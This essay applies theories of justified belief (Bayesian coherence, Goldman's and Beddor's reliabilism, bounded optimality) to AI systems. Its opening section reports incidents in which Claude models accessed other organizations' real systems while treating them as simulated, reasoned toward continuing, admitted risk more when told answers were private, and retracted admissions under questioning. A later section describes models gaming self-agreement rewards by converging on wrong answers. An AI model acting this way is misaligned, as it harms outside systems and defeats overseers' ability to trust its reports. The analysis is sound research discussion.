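Vicki, the woman in the vat, takes a simulation for the real world. The opposite error is more dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and the models mostly took the real world for a simulation.

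A perfectly coherent reasoner could make this mistake. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees something that is 20 times as likely in the real world. By Bayes's theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e)}{P(\text{simulation}\mid e)}=20\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}=\frac{20}{99}$$

The model's credence that its surroundings are real rises from 1% to only 20/119, or about 17%. It has followed every rule of probability and is still badly wrong. Its initial 99% credence that they were simulated might even be well calibrated, if 99 of every 100 sessions with such instructions are simulations. Anthropic suggests that something like this may have contributed, because many of Claude's training environments are simulations, which may bias the models toward assuming they are in another one whenever they are uncertain.

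But a high prior can't be the whole explanation. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the coherent reasoner's credence that the environment is real to 80%, and a third to 99%. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took more than 1,800 actions. When researchers paused the record at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, a yes became much less likely as the session went on, then slightly more likely near the end.

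Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest. This contrast is weaker evidence of incoherence than it appears, because the separate copies had not read the instructions about a simulation, and a coherent reasoner would also have judged the evidence differently in the two situations. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself.

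Other experiments are harder to explain by a prior. When researchers replayed part of the session with stronger signs that the target was real, the model said it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but continued at about the same rate. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with the public internet reliably stopped the model from following its original route. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that its answer was private. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing its task.

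Even a 17% credence that the situation was real should have made a careful agent stop if the action would seriously harm people. In follow-up questioning, the model sometimes admitted a small chance that the situation was real, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that nothing was real. In only 7% did it stop or scale back the action. Being asked about its motives gave the model no evidence that it was in a simulation, so withdrawing the admission was incoherent as well as wrong.

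Newer versions of the models show less of this biased reasoning in Anthropic's tests. But those tests are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

### Systems without a track record

People often have to decide whether to trust a system before anyone has counted its mistakes in the environment where they will use it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a theory for such cases in 2018, called computational reliabilism. They extend Goldman's theory to computers whose steps nobody can fully follow, but they also expect people to have reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four places where the theory looks for such reasons:

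- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results fit the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checks on whether the results hold up when conditions change.
- **Past use:** the successes and failures of earlier applications.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgment of people who understand systems of this kind.

Past use is a track record, so the theory still relies on counting how often a system has been right. For new systems, it suggests other indicators, such as robustness. These are weaker evidence of reliability, because a robust system can give the same wrong answer every time.

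Medicine has long faced this problem, since doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work. They rely on randomized trials. Ratti and Zuchowski examine how far developers can test AI similarly, and cite a trial in which about 80,000 women had their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for the staff. The trial measured the person and the system together, on the patients they would actually see. However, developers may replace a language model within months, while a tablet stays the same for decades. Zhao warns that any such change can make earlier evidence about reliability out of date.

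Schmidt and Blatt think that Durán and Formanek were wrong to ascribe reliability to the computer alone, because a person forms the belief, and people treat the same output differently. In their example, a robot's screen shows the words "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Suppose the system reports a door 100 times and is right 90 times. A user who accepts all 100 reports is right 90% of the time. Another user knows that the system often mistakes large cabinets for doors, and so ignores eight of the false reports but also five true ones. Of the 87 reports this user accepts, 85 are true, or 98%. The second user's way of forming beliefs is more reliable, even though the system is the same.

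Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process has to be more reliable to justify a belief when more is at stake. They use a well-known example about a person who remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and decides to come back then. We may say that this person knows the bank will be open if a late deposit would mean only a small fine, but that they don't know and ought to check if it would be disastrous. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that philosophers disagree about such cases. It seems simpler to say, as with the builder and the fresh concrete, that the evidence is equally strong in both cases and only the harm from a mistake differs. On either view, an evaluator can require more reliability when a mistake would do more harm. For example, a success rate of 95% may be plenty for recommending films and far too low for finding radioactive material.

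Most users can't judge any of this, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to tell the certifiers what the system's main parts are, what problems they expect in each use, and what they have done about those problems. The certifiers would also examine how well users understand the system. Schmidt and Blatt apply this to a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could rely on it in a laboratory with another kind of contamination and conclude that a dangerous room was safe.

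## Combining the two standards

The two standards have opposite weaknesses. The rules of coherence allow Ira, who is certain that the moon is made of green cheese, to keep that opinion forever. The opinion counts against him under Goldman's reliabilism, but that theory covers beliefs that are true or false, so it offers no guidance on how confident a forecaster should be or how much to change that confidence when the barometer falls. Beddor combines the standards in a theory with one part that assesses a reasoner's starting credences and another that assesses how the reasoner changes them.

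### Reliable starting points

Since a credence is neither true nor false, Beddor replaces Goldman's share of true beliefs with average accuracy. To assess a prior, we take all the situations relevantly similar to the reasoner's own, score the prior in each, and average the results. If we measure accuracy by squared error, the average error of a set of credences $c$ over a set of situations $D$ is

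$$\text{error}(c,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w\in D}\;\sum_{p}\big(c(p)-w(p)\big)^2$$

where $w(p)$ is 1 if the claim $p$ is true in situation $w$ and 0 if it is false. A prior is justified only if this error is low enough.

Suppose it rains in half of the relevantly similar situations. The average error is then 0.41 for a credence of 0.9 in rain, 0.34 for a credence of 0.2, and 0.25, the lowest possible, for a credence of 0.5. In general, the best prior credence in a claim is the share of these situations in which the claim is true. The moon is not made of cheese in any situation like ours, so Ira's error on that claim is 1 if he is certain of it and 0.98 if he is 99% sure. His backward expectations about emeralds have a high error for the same reason.

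The prior with the lowest average error over a finite set of situations treats each of them as equally likely and everything else as impossible. Someone with this prior would calculate the expected error of any credences by averaging over exactly those situations, so the expected error equals the average error. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, anyone with coherent credences expects their own to have the lowest error. This prior is coherent because it is a probability distribution, so it has the lowest expected error and therefore the lowest average error.

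A reasoner who wants the most reliable prior has to be coherent, but a reliable prior can still be slightly incoherent. Beddor's example is Ina, who gives credence 1 to a claim that is true in every relevant situation and 0.1 to its negation. Her first credence is perfectly accurate, and her second has a squared error of only 0.01. She would be more accurate if she lowered the second credence to 0, but she is already more accurate than most coherent people would be.

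### Reliable ways of changing one's mind

A credence that responds to evidence needs a different test from a prior. In Beddor's main example, it rains in half of the relevant situations, and looking out of the window gives the right impression 90% of the time. You start with a credence of 0.5 in rain, look out, see what appears to be rain, and move to 0.9. The new credence is clearly an improvement, but if we assessed it as we assess a prior, its average error would be 0.41, up from 0.25, because half of the situations are dry.

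That test would also give the same score to Owen, who got his 80% from old weather records, and the neighbor who drew it from a hat. To tell such people apart, Beddor assesses the updating process itself. He treats it as a rule that produces credences in each situation, and averages the error of whatever it produces. For the situations in which you look out of the window, the results are:

| Process | Credence in rain if it looks rainy | Credence in rain if it looks dry | Average squared error |
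|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Believe your eyes completely | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Conditionalize | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The last figure comes from being nearly right nine times in ten and badly wrong once:

$$0.9\times(1-0.9)^2+0.1\times(0-0.9)^2=0.009+0.081=0.09$$

A process that gave credence 1 to rain whenever it was raining, and 0 whenever it wasn't, would have no error. But nobody could use it, because it would require different credences on a rainy day and a dry day that look alike from the window. Beddor excludes such processes by requiring a process to produce the same credences whenever the evidence is the same.

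Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalizing has the highest expected accuracy by the reasoner's own prior. Beddor applies their theorem to the best prior. By that prior, expected accuracy equals average accuracy over the relevant situations, so the most reliable process anyone can use is to conditionalize the best prior on the evidence. Someone who already has that prior should therefore conditionalize to be right as often as possible in the actual environment, and not just because doing so has the highest expected accuracy by their own prior.

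This also helps with cases like Jones's, for which Goldman had to add an extra condition. In Beddor's version, a curator mistakenly tells Art that the blue sculpture in front of him is a white one under blue lights, and Art stays just as confident that it is blue. Art falls short by the standard of Beddor's theory because someone who trusts curators and conditionalizes would have become much less confident.

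### Bad priors and unnoticed evidence

According to the theorem, a reasoner should conditionalize the best prior, which may not be the one it has. A small difference does little harm. If you slightly overrate your eyesight and move to 0.91 instead of 0.9, and to 0.09 instead of 0.1, your average error is still about 0.09.

A large difference can lead to large errors. Suppose someone starts with a credence of only 1% in rain but knows exactly how reliable the window is. Conditionalizing raises their credence to about 8% when it looks rainy and lowers it to about 0.1% when it looks dry. Their average error is 0.43, which is a little lower than the 0.49 from staying at 1% but much higher than the 0.25 from always saying 50% without looking outside.

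Beddor would advise such a person to conditionalize a better prior. This advice is correct but hard to follow, because people with bad priors expect their own way of updating to be the most reliable. An outside evaluator can use the theory to explain what is wrong with Ira, but it doesn't give Ira a way to find out.

The theorem also assumes that evidence is transparent, meaning that people who learn something also learn that they have learned it. Suppose you notice when it looks rainy, but when it looks dry you notice nothing and don't realize that this is informative. If you conditionalize only on what you learn, your credence in rain rises to 0.9 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second, for an average error of 0.17. Treating the absence of apparent rain as evidence, and lowering your credence to 0.1 in the second case, would reduce the average error to 0.09. Miriam Schoenfield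 proved that the most accurate policy in such cases is to conditionalize on having learned something, rather than on the thing itself. Critics object that this tells people to be certain of something they may have no reason to suspect. Beddor leaves the dispute open.

People often can't conditionalize even when the evidence is transparent, because the calculation is too difficult. Beddor allows for this in how he sets the threshold for being reliable enough, which Goldman had left vague. He suggests that the threshold is the best score the reasoner can actually achieve on the topic. If a rule of thumb is the most reliable process someone can use, the credences it produces can be justified even if they are somewhat incoherent.

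### Checking a gauge against itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described how reliabilism seems to make justification too easy to get. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked the gauge or learned anything about gauges like it. She reasons as follows.

1. On Monday she looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She concludes that the tank is full.
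3. She puts these beliefs together and concludes that the gauge was right on Monday.
4. She does the same every day that week and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Her eyesight and the gauge are reliable, and generalizing from many cases usually is too, so by Goldman's standard her conclusion seems justified. Yet she would have reached the same conclusion about a broken gauge. As Michael Titelbaum points out, she started with no justification for trusting the gauge and seems to have gained it just by reading the gauge repeatedly.

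Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule against such reasoning in 2010. Roughly, if Roxanne infers the fuel level from the readings alone, she can't use that level to support a conclusion that the readings alone don't support. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) objects that this rule forbids too much and that more modest restrictions would be enough to protect reliabilism. *Perfect-Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (Cohen 2025) traces part of the error to misusing the assumption that reasoners remember everything they have learned.

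Beddor derives Weisberg's rule from conditionalization. Roxanne's only evidence is the readings, so her final credence that the gauge is reliable should equal her original credence that it is reliable given those readings. Suppose she starts at 50% and thinks that the tank is equally likely to be full or not on any morning and that a broken gauge would give readings at random. Any series of readings is then as likely from a broken gauge as from a working one, so she should stay at 50%. If she thinks instead that a broken gauge would be stuck on "full", five mornings of "full" should lower her credence to 1/33, or about 3%.

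This seems better than a ban, because readings are sometimes evidence that a gauge works. If the needle falls steadily as Roxanne drives and jumps whenever she refuels, she has good reason to trust it, since a broken gauge probably wouldn't behave that way. Conditionalization allows this conclusion while still excluding the circular one.

But Beddor's theory may let Roxanne trust the gauge without any reasoning. If the gauge works in all relevantly similar situations, the best prior gives credence 1 to the claim that it works, so she would be justified in being certain of this before ever looking at the gauge. Anyone who thought she gained justification too easily by reading the gauge all week will probably be no happier if she has it from the start. Beddor could reply that people always need some trust to begin with, but the theory then gives no reason to check the gauge.

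### Models that mark their own answers

Developers can let a language model reason much as Roxanne does, using its own output to check its answers. In one method of training without an answer key, the model answers each question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for each answer that matches it.

At first this works surprisingly well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, cites a study in which, at the start of training, the most common answer was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gives ten wrong answers and only two of them agree, those two wrongly receive a reward, but the other eight correctly receive none.

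Problems appear later in training, because a model can also increase its reward by agreeing with itself on wrong answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the reward rose suddenly at about the same time as accuracy on new questions collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

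*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 training steps, a three-billion-parameter model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution. Its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sugar, but its final answer was 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. It earned the full reward both times because all its attempts at each question gave the same answer.

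Bayes's theorem explains why agreement is a useful signal early in training and useless later. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers agree more often than wrong ones do. Once the model answers 0 to everything, agreement is certain whether or not the answer is right, so it is no longer evidence. Training that only penalizes incoherence has the same weakness.

An outside check can prevent the collapse. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when the most common answer had to pass a check in the proof assistant Lean, average scores were close to those from training on the true answers (35.40 against 35.56 for one model). Obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems carefully. Methods that used no outside information could delay collapse but couldn't correct a model that was consistently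 wrong.

It isn't settled when a model can safely do without such checks. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards have something in common. That seems like the right focus, because scattered errors can largely cancel out, while errors in the same direction all train the model to make the same mistake.

### The best use of limited computation

Another way to combine the standards starts from the fact that thinking takes time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that perfect rationality was the wrong ideal for AI research. A perfectly rational chess player would always choose the best move given its information, but no computer could find that move before its clock ran out. A program that would eventually find the best move isn't useful if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long.

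They proposed to judge programs instead of individual choices. For a given machine $M$, consider every program $l$ that the machine can run. Let $V(l,M,E)$ be how well the program does in environment $E$, including any harm from being late, and let $p(E)$ be the probability that it will face that environment. The bounded-optimal program is the one that does best on average:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l}\;\sum_{E}p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

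In one of their examples, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 6 seconds away, the machine should run the five-second procedure, because the seven-second one won't finish in time. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, running the seven-second procedure alone is worth 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time in only 30% of cases, while running the five-second procedure alone is worth 0.25.

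The agent doesn't have to be coherent. Russell and Subramanian care first about what an agent does, and not "even whether it thinks at all". The probabilities $p(E)$ belong to the designer, who reasons like a Bayesian about which environments are likely. The program only has to get good results in them. The best program for a small computer may therefore be a simple rule that sometimes contradicts itself, like the two-point rule for comparing cities.

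Psychologists have applied the idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic as the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of using it:

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of thinking}]\Big)$$

The choice is limited to heuristics that a human brain can carry out. For example, a brain might be able to count and remember but not apply Bayes's theorem. Solving this equation could take more effort than the original problem, but people don't have to solve it themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and development have already found good heuristics for most of our decisions.

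Suppose we measure effort in the same units as squared error. In the window example, looking outside and believing your eyes reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.10, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.15 in effort. Calculating the exact credence reduces the error by only another 0.01. If the calculation takes more effort than that, you should skip it and believe your eyes. The verdict is different under Beddor's theory if you can do the calculation, because your credence is then less reliable than it could have been. For a question as minor as today's rain, taking effort into account seems more sensible.

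Researchers can use this approach to criticize people's reasoning as well as to excuse it. In experiments that reward people for the number of correct judgments they make in a limited time, people tend to gather too much evidence before deciding, whereas the usual complaint is that they think too little.

Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a research method and not a new standard for judging people, although they also describe bounded optimality as a realistic standard for ways of thinking. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method but not the standard. In another commentary, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". If researchers may add a new mental limit whenever people do badly, they can make almost any behavior look like the best use of limited resources.

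### Language models on a budget

The limits are easier to specify for a language model, because an evaluator can set them. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once and a single budget for all of them, equal to either 20% or 80% of the computation the model would normally use. The problems covered mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, with and without tools. Each model had also been run on every problem separately at several budgets, to calculate how many problems it could have solved by dividing the shared budget in the best way.

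For six leading models, this best division did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. With tools and the tighter budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.6 of the six programming problems, but would have solved 4.9 with the best division. The models without tools did worse on the last problem than on the first, although the order was random. They apparently spent their budget on problems as they came, whether or not that was the best use of it.

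The comparison is harsh, because the best division uses results that the model couldn't have known in advance. Wang and colleagues treat it as a reference point, not a usable strategy. They also tried a simple rule that a model can follow, taking one step on every problem before taking a second step on any. This raised DeepSeek's programming score from 2.6 to 4.1, so much of the gap there was avoidable, but it lowered the abstract reasoning score of Tencent's Hy-3 from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule works for programming because running a program shows quickly which problems deserve more effort.

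Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favorable conclusion. They asked DeepSeek and Qwen models to work out which two variables determined a result. With few variables, the models mostly checked each possible pair in turn. With more, they tended to go through the results one at a time, eliminating the pairs that didn't fit. The models made this switch less, or not at all, when each result eliminated fewer pairs. For example, with 16 variables, half of them on, a positive result leaves 28 of the 120 possible pairs if both of the right variables must be on, and 64 if exactly one must be.

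Hu and colleagues conclude that models learn to conserve computation even when their training doesn't reward it. The models seem to respond to the structure of the task. But the researchers identified strategies from the models' written reasoning, and the size of the task explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy. They also didn't test whether another strategy would have given each model equally accurate answers with less effort, as a claim of resource rationality requires. The two studies are compatible, since a model could choose a sensible method for one problem and still divide its effort badly among six.

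### Which situations, and whose abilities

Both combinations need someone to choose which situations to average over. Beddor considers situations close to the reasoner's own and situations in which its faculties work normally, but doesn't decide between them. Russell and Subramanian leave the choice to the designer. The choice can change the verdict completely. Owen's credence of 0.8 in rain is the best prior in his own town, but in the desert town, where it rains on 5% of days, its average error would be 0.61. If the relevant situations include equal numbers of days in both towns, the best prior is 0.425, which isn't the best for either town alone.

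The principle of indifference fails because people can divide up the possibilities in different ways. Beddor hopes to avoid this problem by spreading credence only over relevantly similar situations. This works if the world somehow determines which situations those are. But an evaluator who has to list and count them faces much the same problem, along with the generality problem of deciding which cases are similar enough.

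Basing the standard on ability causes a different problem. Suppose two medical models estimate patients' chances of having a disease. One has a Brier score of 0.20 and can't do better, while the other has a score of 0.06 but could achieve 0.05. Only the first model's credences are justified by Beddor's threshold, yet any patient should prefer the second model's.

The results of Wang and colleagues are similar. On programming problems without tools and with the looser budget, GLM-5.2 solved 1.72 problems on average but could have solved 2.08 with the best division of that budget, a shortfall of 17%. Qwen3.7-Max solved 3.44 of a possible 5.24, a shortfall of 34%. Qwen solved twice as many problems as GLM but did worse relative to its own abilities.

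It is also unclear what a model can do. A person's brain sets fairly firm limits, but a developer can give a model more time, better instructions or further training. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave more coherent stock forecasts when it saw all the questions together. Whether it did as well as it could in separate sessions depends on whether we count the question format as one of its limits.

A score relative to ability is useful to a developer deciding what to improve. Qwen's larger shortfall suggests that it would gain more than GLM from learning to divide its budget better. Qwen is still the better choice for a customer with six programming problems, unless it costs much more to run. Its cost could differ from GLM's because each model's budget in this test depended on how much computation it normally uses.
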